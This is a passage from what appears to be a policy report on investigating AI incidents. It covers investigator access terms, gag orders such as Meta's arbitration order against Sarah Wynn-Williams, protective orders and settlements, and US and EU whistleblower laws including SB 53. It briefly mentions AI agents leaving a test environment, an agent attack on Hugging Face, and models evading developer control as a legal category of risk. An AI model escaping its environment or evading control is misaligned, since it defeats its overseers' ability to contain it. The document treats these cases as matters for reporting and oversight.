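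2. Data and models. The company explains in writing how it selected the records and what it left out. It keeps a working copy of any model it shuts down. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either, which may have been a sensible precaution. But investigators could still ask for a few supervised tests.
3. Choice of witnesses. The investigators pick whom to interview from the staff rota, the list of people who launched the system and the names of those who handled its alerts. Contractors and recent leavers are included. Someone takes a short account from each on the first day, even if the full interview has to wait.
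4. Staff interviews without managers. Nobody from management or the company's legal department attends or receives the notes, though the employee may bring her own lawyer or another representative. The company tells her in writing that her NDA does not prevent her from answering. The investigators tell her how they will describe her in the report, and warn her if colleagues could recognise her anyway.
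5. Redaction limits. The company may remove personal data, unrepaired security flaws and specific trade secrets, and gives a reason for each cut. It can't remove or soften a conclusion. The investigators may say what kind of information is missing and whether it made them more or less worried. If the two sides disagree, a referee they chose in advance decides within a week.
6. Other edits. The investigators keep a list of every change the company asks for, including changes of tone, and publish it when it no longer reveals anything sensitive.
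7. Payment and future access. The investigators take no fee and disclose anything they receive free. The company promises access for a fixed period or to a fixed number of incidents, so that it can't end the arrangement because of one critical report.
8. Protection for company contacts. The employee who deals with the investigators gets a letter that says what she may share. The company can't change the rules retroactively, and the investigators may tell the public if it removes her during the inquiry or in the year after it.

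The last of these costs a company very little, since it has to decide what its contact may share anyway. Such a letter would not have prevented OpenAI from dismissing Korbak if he had broken its terms, but both of them could have pointed to the same document. A version for a lawyer to adapt might read:

> [Name] is the company's contact for the investigation of [incident]. They may answer the investigators' questions and share [types of records] through [channels]. They may not share [exceptions]. If they are unsure, they can ask [name], who will answer in writing within one working day. The company will not discipline or dismiss them for sharing information as this letter allows, or for an honest mistake that they report promptly. If the company believes they have broken these terms, it will give them its reasons in writing, and someone outside their chain of management will hear their reply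 before the company acts. Any change to these terms applies only from the day they receive it. The protection continues after the investigation ends.

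## Gag orders, sealed records and confidential settlements

Written terms of access help while a company and an investigator are cooperating, but a lawsuit or arbitration can stop a witness from talking or hide what she has already said. In the United States this usually happens in one of four ways.

| Restriction | Who can ask for it | Test | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator's order not to speak | A party to a contract with an arbitration clause | In an emergency, usually whether that party is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair | Ask the arbitrator to lift it, or ask a court to set it aside on narrow grounds |
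| Protective order over evidence exchanged before trial | A party, or anyone who has to hand over evidence | "Good cause" in federal court | Object to the label on a document, or ask the judge to change the order |
| Sealing of court records | Usually a party | Stricter, often "compelling reasons" if the record bears on the merits | Anyone, including a newspaper, can ask the judge to unseal it |
| Confidential settlement | Nobody has to ask, because the parties simply agree | Usually none, unless a judge must approve the deal | Argue that the term is void, often only after the other side tries to enforce it |

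The hypothetical operator could face the first if her contract has an arbitration clause and she talks to a reporter. The cyclist's lawsuit could lead to the other three.

### Meta's order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams worked on public policy at Facebook, now Meta, from 2011 until it dismissed her in 2017. She then signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause and an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. In *SWW Complaint* (2026), Wynn-Williams says she had no reasonable alternative to signing because she needed health cover for herself and two young children. Meta says she agreed to arbitrate when she accepted $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

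In March 2025 Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses Meta of misconduct and two of its executives of sexual harassment. Four days before it came out, Meta asked for an emergency arbitration. Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025) reports that the arbitrator found Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order. Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing. In her *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she says Meta sent notice only to an old email address that it knew she no longer used.

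The motion quotes the order, which forbids her to:

- make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta;
- promote the book, on a tour or otherwise;
- publish or distribute it further, as far as she controls that;
- repeat or amplify earlier comments of this kind, which she must also retract.

The order also applies to her lawyers. Her publisher told Fortune (2025) that the order does not refer to the book's claims, so it is poor evidence that any of them are false. Meta's spokesman nevertheless said that the ruling "affirms" that a "false and defamatory book" should never have been published.

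She cannot tell from the order's wording what she may do. By her account, the arbitrator now handling the main case warned that she would break the order by voluntarily appearing at an event where she should know that her book will be on sale and that her presence will probably help to sell it. He declined to say how this applied to the Hay Festival in Wales in May 2026. She sat silently through the panel she had been due to speak on, and Meta then asked for further sanctions, citing press reports that sales had risen. In the main case Meta wants $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, so sixteen breaches would cost her more than the $780,000. Meta said that as of September 2025 she had not had to pay anything, according to a Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta's UK Arbitration 'Threatens to Bankrupt' Facebook Whistleblower, Says Her Lawyer*.

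Wynn-Williams left Meta nine years ago and is not an AI incident witness, but the emergency arbitrator's reasoning in her case should worry investigators. When he refused to lift the order, he suggested that she could not hold informal discussions with legislators, because they might repeat her allegations in public. She testified at a Senate hearing nine days later. A safety investigator's first phone call to a witness is also informal, so by the same reasoning an operator under such an order could break it by answering questions.

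Meta says she took a large severance payment and broke the agreement that came with it. The company told Fortune (2026) that she is using the legal process to sell books, and called her book "divorced from reality, disparaging and riddled with false claims." Holding people to a bargain they were paid for is reasonable, but the case for doing so is weaker when the order also stops true statements about matters that affect the public.

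In June 2026 she asked a federal court in California to set the order aside and declare the two clauses unenforceable, according to Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026). She makes two main arguments:

- The order is a prior restraint, meaning that it bans speech before anyone has decided that the speech is unlawful. She says no court could have issued it, and that the arbitration rules give an arbitrator no more power than a court.
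- A 2022 federal law lets people with sexual harassment disputes reject arbitration clauses that they signed earlier. This would not help the taxi operator, whose dispute is about a camera.

A judge heard the case in August, and the arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. The interim order still bound her in late November.

Other witnesses might have trouble getting into federal court to challenge an arbitrator's award. The College of Commercial Arbitrators' *Feliu Case Summaries June 2026* (2026) explains that a federal court can't hear such a challenge just because the underlying dispute raises a federal question. A court that has already ruled on a request to compel arbitration keeps its jurisdiction, but otherwise the witness may need to go to state court.

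*Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an essay in which Wynn-Williams describes the gag's effect on her: "You start to rehearse sentences before you say them."

### Britain's plan to restrict NDAs

In November 2026 Wynn-Williams gave the annual Orwell lecture in London. She could not discuss her own case, but she called for protection for people inside AI companies who want to raise the alarm. She argued that lawmakers, journalists and courts can only look at these companies from outside, while "the people who know are on the inside." Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, adds that she welcomed the prime minister's new plan to restrict NDAs but wanted it to cover agreements already signed.

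Andy Burnham had announced that plan the same week. Mahmood (2026), in *Andy Burnham pledges crackdown on use of NDAs to ‘silence’ victims*, reports that from January employers will no longer be able to enforce confidentiality clauses against workers who have experienced or witnessed harassment, or use NDAs to silence victims of crime. The UK government counts non-disparagement clauses as NDAs. Moran (2026), in *NDAs must never be used to silence victims*, says plans to protect freelancers are due next year.

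The plan does not appear to cover safety concerns. Irwin Mitchell's *Non-Disclosure Agreements* explains that the Employment Rights Act 2025 will void terms that stop workers from speaking about harassment, discrimination or the employer's response to them. The UK government's earlier announcement, *Victims freed from silence under NDA reform*, promised that victims and direct witnesses of crime could talk to anyone, for any purpose. A late camera image is not harassment, and in most cases it is not a crime. Burnham also wrote that NDAs should protect "sensitive business information or commercial interests", and a taxi company would probably say that a fault in its camera link falls under both categories.

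A British operator could still make a protected disclosure under the Employment Rights Act 1996 if she met its conditions, while a victim of harassment could tell anyone. Even an existing right may not be enough if the contract seems to deny it. Parliament's Women and Equalities Committee wrote that NDAs cannot legally prevent people from reporting a crime but have clearly deterred them from doing so. If ministers add a safety exception, they should make employers print it in the NDA.

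### Protective orders and sealed records

If the cyclist sues, each side has to hand over evidence and let the other side question its witnesses under oath before trial. The taxi company will probably want a protective order before it hands anything over. The cyclist's lawyers may well agree, because they get the documents sooner. The company can then usually mark documents "confidential" itself, and the judge may never look at most of them. If the operator testifies about the late image, the transcript may be marked confidential too. The cyclist's lawyers might then be unable to show it to a road regulator or to another cyclist hurt in the same way.

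A protective order normally restricts only what people learn through the lawsuit. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an order against a newspaper partly because the paper could still publish the same information if it came from another source. A typical order would therefore not stop the operator from describing what she saw at work. She may not realise this, so the lawyers should tell her in writing.

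A safety investigator can ask the parties to write an exception into a protective order so that they can share safety information. In 2016 NHTSA recommended that protective orders and settlements in vehicle cases let the parties send the agency relevant safety information. The recommendation isn't binding, but a lawyer can show it to a judge.

Sealing is harder to get because the public has a right to see court records. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that a company needs compelling reasons to seal papers filed with a motion that is more than tangentially related to the merits, even if the motion comes well before trial. The court sided with the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that wanted to unseal documents in a case about an alleged fault in Chrysler cars. But the right covers only documents filed with the court. If the taxi case settles early, the operator's transcript may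 stay in a law firm's files and never reach the court.

### What settlements remove from view

Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter on undisclosed terms less than two weeks after its test car killed her. The settlement meant that their lawyers would not question the safety driver, her managers or the engineers under oath. The public still learned a great deal about the crash because the police and the NTSB investigated it. But the NTSB investigates few automated-vehicle crashes, so after most of them a settlement could remove the only inquiry with the power to compel testimony.

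Walter Huang's family sued Tesla in 2019 and settled in April 2024, just before the trial was due to begin. Tesla asked the court to keep the amount secret, arguing that other claimants might treat it as evidence of liability. Some testimony was already public by then, including a deposition in which Tesla's head of Autopilot software said the company had staged a 2016 video promoting its self-driving technology. Because of the settlement, jurors never heard the witnesses or decided whether Autopilot was at fault.

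Another Tesla case did reach a verdict. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Tesla said it could not find key data from the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes. Tesla attributed its failure to find the data to mistakes and denied hiding it. In August 2025 a jury found the company 33% responsible, leaving it liable for about $243 million in damages.

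All this came out in open court partly because Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, and it came out more than six years after the crash, too late to warn other drivers. A trial is a poor substitute for a safety investigation, because a jury decides who should pay, based on evidence that two opposing sides have selected. But the recovered data would have been just as useful to safety investigators.

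### The US rule against gag clauses in whistleblower settlements

Some settlements do need official approval. If a worker complains to the workplace-safety agency OSHA that her employer punished her for reporting a problem, and the two sides settle during the investigation, OSHA reviews the agreement. In September 2016 it published guidelines on the terms it would reject. Morgan Lewis' *OSHA Increases Scrutiny of Whistleblower Settlement Agreements* (2016) lists four kinds:

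- limits on giving information to the government, filing a complaint or testifying;
- a duty to notify the employer before talking to the government;
- a statement that the worker has not reported anything, or knows of no violation;
- a waiver of any government whistleblower award.

The third resembles the form Deepwater Horizon survivors initialled to say they were not witnesses. Wynn-Williams says her severance agreement contained a term much like the fourth.

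OSHA also objected to broad confidentiality terms that apply "except as provided by law", since a worker may not know what the law provides. It can require a sentence that spells out the worker's rights, including the right to speak to the government without notifying the employer. *OSHA Joins the SEC in Attacking Confidentiality and Other Provisions* (Ellis, Jones and Griffith) adds that the agency may reject fixed damages that are clearly out of proportion to the expected loss. Meta's $50,000 per breach is at least open to question on that ground.

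OSHA enforces more than 20 whistleblower laws, and Ellis and colleagues point out that these laws cover privately held companies. But the guidelines apply only to settlements submitted to OSHA for approval, not to an ordinary severance agreement or the cyclist's settlement with the taxi company. OSHA can also change guidance more easily than a formal regulation, so a worker should check the current version.

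### Compelled testimony

A dispute can also force people to speak. A subpoena overrides an NDA, a non-disparagement clause and the secrecy terms of a settlement, because private parties can't agree to withhold evidence from a court or an agency with the power to demand it. An arbitrator's authority also comes from a contract, so a subpoena should override a gag order like the one Meta obtained, though a careful witness would ask her lawyer to get that confirmed first.

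Several things survive a subpoena:

- Legal privilege still protects what the witness told the company's lawyers in confidence, though not the facts.
- A witness can refuse to give answers that might incriminate her.
- Another court's protective order or seal stays in force until that court changes it.
- A US subpoena is hard to enforce against a remote operator in the Philippines.

A witness cannot refuse to answer a question because the answer would reveal a trade secret, but a judge can limit who hears it. She has less protection for information she volunteers than for her answers to questions, so the investigator should finish with a broad question, such as "What else do you know about earlier problems?"

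A subpoena can help a willing witness as well as force a reluctant one. If the operator wants to talk but is afraid of breaching her contract, an agency can arrange with her to issue a subpoena. She can then truthfully tell the company that she had no choice.

Courts have used these powers against senior people in social media cases. In July 2026 a Los Angeles judge ordered Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to testify at a second trial over harm to young users, according to Law360's *Meta's Zuckerberg Ordered Back For 2nd LA Social Media Trial*. In August a federal judge refused a request from Meta that would have kept a whistleblower from testifying for state attorneys general, calling it a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*.

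AI companies now face similar demands. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in October 2026. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. If a company resists, the FTC must ask a court to enforce the demand. Executives may not know which alerts the staff on duty dismissed, so the agency should also question those staff. The law generally keeps what the FTC collects this way confidential, so incident investigators outside the agency may never see it unless the agency brings a case.

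California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case goes forward, the state's lawyers should be able to question OpenAI's staff under oath about matters that METR's inquiry left out, such as why the company took so long to recognise its own agents. They could also question former employees, including Tomek Korbak, who was METR's contact there. OpenAI will probably ask for a protective order, and a settlement could end the questioning before any testimony becomes public. The state can more easily refuse secrecy terms than an injured person who needs settlement money for hospital bills.

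### Reasons for secrecy and an exception for public hazards

An injured cyclist may want a quick payment and no public argument about her medical history. If she could not offer the taxi company secrecy, it might pay her less or make her wait for a trial. She may also want to hide the amount from relatives or strangers who would ask for some of it. The company has a fair claim to protect its source code, and passengers may appear in the footage.

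None of this requires hiding a danger that could hurt someone else. Since 1990, Florida law has barred courts from making orders that conceal a public hazard and has made agreements that conceal one void. News organisations can challenge such orders and agreements, and trade secrets unrelated to the hazard stay protected. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a federal law that would make judges consider public health and safety before approving secrecy, but it has not passed.

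Florida's definition covers a product or procedure that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". The camera link would qualify if it contributed to the crash and the company had not fixed it. The two earlier evenings, when the car braked in time, would not have counted on their own. A law written for AI incidents should cover near misses, at least for reports to a safety agency.

The cyclist does not have to wait for a new law. Her lawyer can propose a settlement term like this one, adapted to local law:

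> The parties will keep the amount of this settlement private. Nothing in this agreement stops either party, or any witness, from describing the incident, its causes or earlier warnings to a government body or a safety investigator working for one. They do not need a subpoena or the other party's permission. Before anyone returns or destroys evidence under this agreement or a court order, the company will offer a copy to [agency] and allow it 60 days to reply.

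The last sentence matters because protective orders often require the injured person's lawyers to return or destroy the company's documents when the case ends. If a protective order is already in force, the judge would have to change it before the agency could receive its copy.

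## Choosing a legally protected route for a report

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated" (quoted in Bullock and Arnold).

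The letter asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It also asked them to support open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

The hypothetical remote-assistance operator has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the delay in the camera images may not break any rule. Whether the law protects her if she tells a regulator depends on where she works and who employs her.

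### Five questions

She can test any whistleblower law by asking these questions in order:

1. Am I covered? Some laws protect only employees, or only employees with certain duties.
2. Is this subject covered? Some laws protect only reports of broken laws, while others also protect reports of danger.
3. To whom may I report? A law may protect a letter to a regulator but not a call to a journalist.
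4. What proof do I need? She usually needs a reasonable belief when she reports and, if her employer punishes her, evidence that links the punishment to the report.
5. What remedy would I have? It might be her job back, money, or a court order to stop the retaliation.

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, she can move on to the next law. More than one law can protect the same report.

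These laws were in force in early December 2026:

- California's SB 53, since January 2026, covers dangers from the most powerful AI models.
- Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute, covers every industry.
- Section 740 of New York's Labor Law and the Illinois Whistleblower Act also cover every industry. Illinois broadened its law in January 2025.
- The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026.

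Illinois' SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act both take effect on January 1, 2027, but only the Illinois law has whistleblower protections. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6. Its whistleblower terms closely follow California's. The RAISE Act originally protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March removed those protections. AI workers in New York can still use section 740.

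### Who the laws cover

SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic risk only if they come from a "covered employee". According to the definitions at FindLaw, this is an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include loss of control over a model that injures someone, and theft of model weights that leads to injury or loss of property.

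Courts have not settled how many people this covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent theft of the weights. A narrow reading could cover only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. An on-call engineer who answers alerts may or may not be covered.

SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 LawAI counted just two that were publicly known, OpenAI and xAI, though the number is probably higher now.

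Neither California law protects self-employed contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. An early draft of SB 53 did cover contractors, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

The operator is better protected than a self-employed tester because she is an employee, though not of the taxi company. California's general statute, reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), covers her. It also defines "employer" to include a "client employer", roughly a business that gets its workers through a labour contractor, so the taxi company may also be liable if it retaliates against her.

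New York and Illinois protect more contract workers. New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* shows that section 740 covers former employees and individual contractors who don't employ anyone. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* covers contract workers unless they are free from the company's control, work outside its usual business or premises, and have an established trade of their own. A data labeller who follows one company's detailed instructions would probably not meet all three conditions, so the law would protect her.

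### Danger or a broken law

California's general statute protects only reports of a violation of a law, rule or regulation, though the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe there was one. SB 53 goes further by protecting covered employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. But it defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

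- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk of killing exactly 50 people would not qualify, because the threshold is more than 50. LawAI points out that hundreds of deaths might not count if they happened separately, and that a cyberattack directed by a person falls outside the second category however large it is.

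An employee can sometimes avoid the threshold by reporting a violation instead. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids certain false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking any of these rules violates state law, so an employee can report it under the general statute even if she is not a "covered employee". For example, an engineer who can't show that more than 50 people are at risk may be able to show that the company skipped a test it had committed to in its framework.

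The operator could try the same approach. If the taxi company failed to report the crash to NHTSA on time, that was probably a violation.

In New York and Illinois, her report wouldn't need to involve a violation. Both states protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which could be a danger to one cyclist. She would need a reasonable belief in New York and a good-faith belief in Illinois. However, both laws refer to an activity, policy or practice of the employer, and the camera link belongs to the taxi company, not her employer. She should therefore describe how her own employer times her answers and has her approve paths using delayed images.

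### Who may receive the report

Under SB 53 (text at FindLaw), a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that it may exclude members of Congress. New York's law expressly includes members of Congress and their staff.

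None of these US laws expressly protects a report to a journalist. SB 53's list does not include private safety groups such as METR either. This matters to anyone in the position of Tomek Korbak, METR's contact at OpenAI, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026.

New York generally requires workers to try to tell a supervisor, and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem, before they report it to a public body. Workers can skip this step in some cases, including when the danger is imminent and serious, when they reasonably believe the employer would destroy evidence, or when the supervisor already knows and won't act. The operator's two reports to her shift lead probably meet this requirement, but she should keep copies of them.

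This duty to notify her employer applies when she approaches the public body first. Section 740 separately protects a worker who provides information to a public body that is already investigating, without requiring that notice. If a public investigator contacts her first, she may therefore not have to notify her employer.

In Illinois the operator could also report to a supervisor at the taxi company. The law covers reports to supervisors at organisations that have a contract with her employer, provided that the supervisor makes her employer aware of the report.

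SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person who reported each month on its investigation. Every quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. But if only a small safety team can use the channel, managers may guess who wrote a report, and LawAI notes that the law doesn't forbid them from trying to find out. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief, which is a stricter test.

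Whichever route an employee takes, she should leave out technical secrets the recipient doesn't need. California's general whistleblower statute does not protect her from discipline for revealing trade secrets, but SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception.

### Proof and remedies after retaliation

Suppose the operator reports the late image to a regulator on Monday, and on Friday the contractor cuts her shifts, saying her answers are too slow. Even if the report is protected, she still has to show that the cut was connected to it.

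California makes retaliation easier to prove than it is in an ordinary lawsuit. Under SB 53, the employee must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. Claims under the state's general whistleblower statute follow the same two steps, under a separate Labor Code rule. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2022, in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*, that this rule applies to those claims rather than an older test, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

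New York gives an employer a defence if it acted on grounds other than the report, and the statute does not mention clear and convincing evidence. In Illinois, the employer must have acted solely on those other grounds.

In this example, an operator who counts to three before she answers will be slower than one who doesn't, so her caution gives the contractor real response times it could cite as a reason to punish her. She would need her response times from before and after the report, and evidence of how the contractor treated colleagues who were just as slow.

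Reporting anonymously also makes retaliation harder to prove. If she loses her shifts afterwards, she has to show that the contractor knew or suspected she was the source. She should keep a dated copy of the report and proof that she sent it, even if nobody at work ever sees them.

The remedies also differ:

- New York allows reinstatement or pay in place of it, lost wages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000. It also allows punitive damages for wilful or malicious retaliation. She has two years to sue.
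- Illinois allows reinstatement, back pay with interest, up to $10,000 in additional damages and legal fees, and requires a further $10,000 penalty payable to the worker. The attorney general can also sue. Retaliation is a misdemeanour.
- California's general statute allows damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000, which goes to the employee.

Lawyers disagree about whether employees can recover damages under SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that covered employees can sue for them. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the law lacks compensatory and punitive damages and expects lawsuits over what a court may award. The statute expressly mentions legal fees and court orders, and says its remedies add to those in other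 laws, so an employee who reported a violation can also claim damages under the general statute. Someone who reported only a danger that broke no law has a greater risk of recovering no damages.

SB 53's provisions on court orders may help more than its penalties. A judge deciding whether to issue a temporary order must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. LawAI calls the $10,000 penalty meagre. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 in under 11 minutes.

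Illinois' SB 315 copies much of SB 53 but leaves out its rules on proof and court orders. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* says the Act creates no private right to sue. An employee may still be able to sue under the state's Whistleblower Act, which BillTrack50 reports SB 315 also amends to protect good-faith reports that a company violated the new law. SB 315 usefully adds the state's emergency management agency as a recipient of reports. It also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, but the exemption refers to section 30, while the whistleblower terms are in section 20. Legislators should fix this apparent drafting error before a witness has to rely on the exemption for confidentiality.

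### The EU directive and the AI Office

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, self-employed contractors, the staff of contractors and subcontractors, former workers and job applicants. LawAI notes that it also protects family members, whereas SB 53's own terms do not. But California's general statute bars employers from punishing an employee for a relative's report, which could help couples who work for the same company.

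Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act. Reporting a danger is not enough to qualify for protection if no breach is involved, so the Right to Warn signatories' objection still has some force in Europe. But the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that ignores a serious danger may therefore be breaking the law, and an employee who reports it needs only reasonable grounds to believe that it is.

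She can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The directive also protects her if she goes public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. Authorities must generally keep her identity confidential. If she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer must justify what it did. A contract can't waive these rights. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so the remedies vary.

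In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a channel for whistleblowers. They can write anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions through a secure inbox. The channel suits an engineer at a model developer much better than a taxi operator or a nurse, who would normally go to a national authority. An engineer in San Francisco might have useful information for the AI Office, but European law would probably give her little protection if her employer dismissed her in California.

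### The federal bill

No general US federal law protects private-sector workers who report AI dangers. Some statutes cover particular industries or subjects, such as railways, food safety and securities fraud. Another protects employees who report vehicle defects, but only if they work for a vehicle manufacturer, parts supplier or dealer, so it may not cover employees of a contractor that supplies only remote assistance.

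Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three Republican and three Democratic colleagues. It would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology. The danger standard already applies to reports by federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. Bullock and Arnold think very speculative fears would probably fall outside the bill, as would reports to the media or watchdog groups.

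The rights in the bill "may not be waived or altered by any contract", so an NDA could not remove them. The whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg write in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the bill would also override arbitration clauses signed before the dispute. A worker who won her case could get her job back and receive lost pay, damages and legal fees.

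In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same terms in an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended protection to contractors, while Ronickher and Rothberg say the original bill already covered them. The amendment was still pending on August 20, and neither it nor the original bill appears to have become law by early December. Congress often finishes the defence bill in December, so anyone who wants to rely on the amendment would need to check whether the final text includes it.

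### Three workers under each law

The table compares the operator with two other invented witnesses, an engineer and a nurse. The engineer is on call at a large frontier developer when an alert shows her that AI agents have left their test environment. Her manager tells her to close the ticket. The nurse works for a hospital and notices that a diagnostic tool keeps missing the same condition. Neither the operator nor the nurse knows whether anyone has broken a rule. Each row assumes that the witness works where the law in that row applies and reports to a permitted authority.

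| Law | Operator employed by a contractor | On-call engineer | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | No. Her employer is not a frontier developer and the danger is too small | Perhaps, if incident response makes her a "covered employee" and the risk is catastrophic or the company broke SB 53 | No. A hospital is not a frontier developer |
| Section 1102.5, California | Only if she reasonably believes someone broke a rule, such as the duty to report a crash | Yes for a suspected violation, including of SB 53, but not for a lawful danger | Only for a suspected violation, though a separate state law protects reports of unsafe care |
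| Section 740, New York | Probably. She has already told her shift lead | Probably. Her manager already knows and seems unwilling to act | Probably, once she has told a supervisor or if an exception applies |
| Whistleblower Act, Illinois | Probably, if she describes her own employer's practice | Yes, if she believes in good faith that the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, on the same condition |
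| SB 315, Illinois, from January 2027 | No | Perhaps, as under SB 53 | No |
| EU directive | Yes, if she suspects a breach, more likely of vehicle-safety law than of the AI Act | Yes, if she suspects a breach of the AI Act | Yes, if she suspects a breach, for now probably of medical-device law |
| Federal bill, not in force | Depends on how the final text treats contractors' staff | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Unclear, because the bill is aimed at AI insiders |

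The EU answer for the nurse will change when the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in medical devices start to apply, in August 2027 at the earliest.

Some witnesses fall outside most of these laws. Neither state law covers a self-employed data labeller in California. A remote operator in the Philippines probably can't use any of these laws. SB 53 doesn't protect an outside evaluator who finds a dangerous fault at a California developer, even if she helps a government investigation.

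### Too narrow or too easy to abuse

Most published criticism of SB 53 is that it protects too little. Ronickher and Rothberg object that it excludes most workers at AI companies and doesn't cover harms such as biased hiring and damage to children's mental health. LawAI worries that nobody can calculate whether a new kind of risk will cause more than 50 casualties, so people who are unsure will stay silent. It also doubts that a report would lead to much, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken and no federal agency has established authority over these risks.

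The main objection to a broad law is that it would protect people who leak trade secrets to competitors. LawAI's guide for legislators adds that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or hostile governments copy it. These are good reasons to limit who may receive a report and to give the recipient a secure way to handle it. They don't justify a threshold of 50 casualties, because a report about a danger to five people need not reveal more secrets than one about a danger to five hundred.

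Critics also feared that paying successful employees' legal fees would encourage them to sue instead of settling. Seyfarth notes that California's legislature was not convinced and added fee awards to its general statute in 2020. New York lets a judge order an employee to pay the employer's costs if her claim had no basis in law or fact. This rule should discourage invented claims, but it might also frighten an operator with a good claim and no savings. Excluding contractors to prevent frivolous suits would be worse, since contractors are no more likely than employees to invent a danger.

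The new AI laws have met less resistance than other AI regulation. LawAI found that some prominent opponents of an earlier California AI safety bill approved of the SB 53 draft. Bullock and Arnold saw little vocal opposition to the federal bill in mid-2025.

### How people have reported so far

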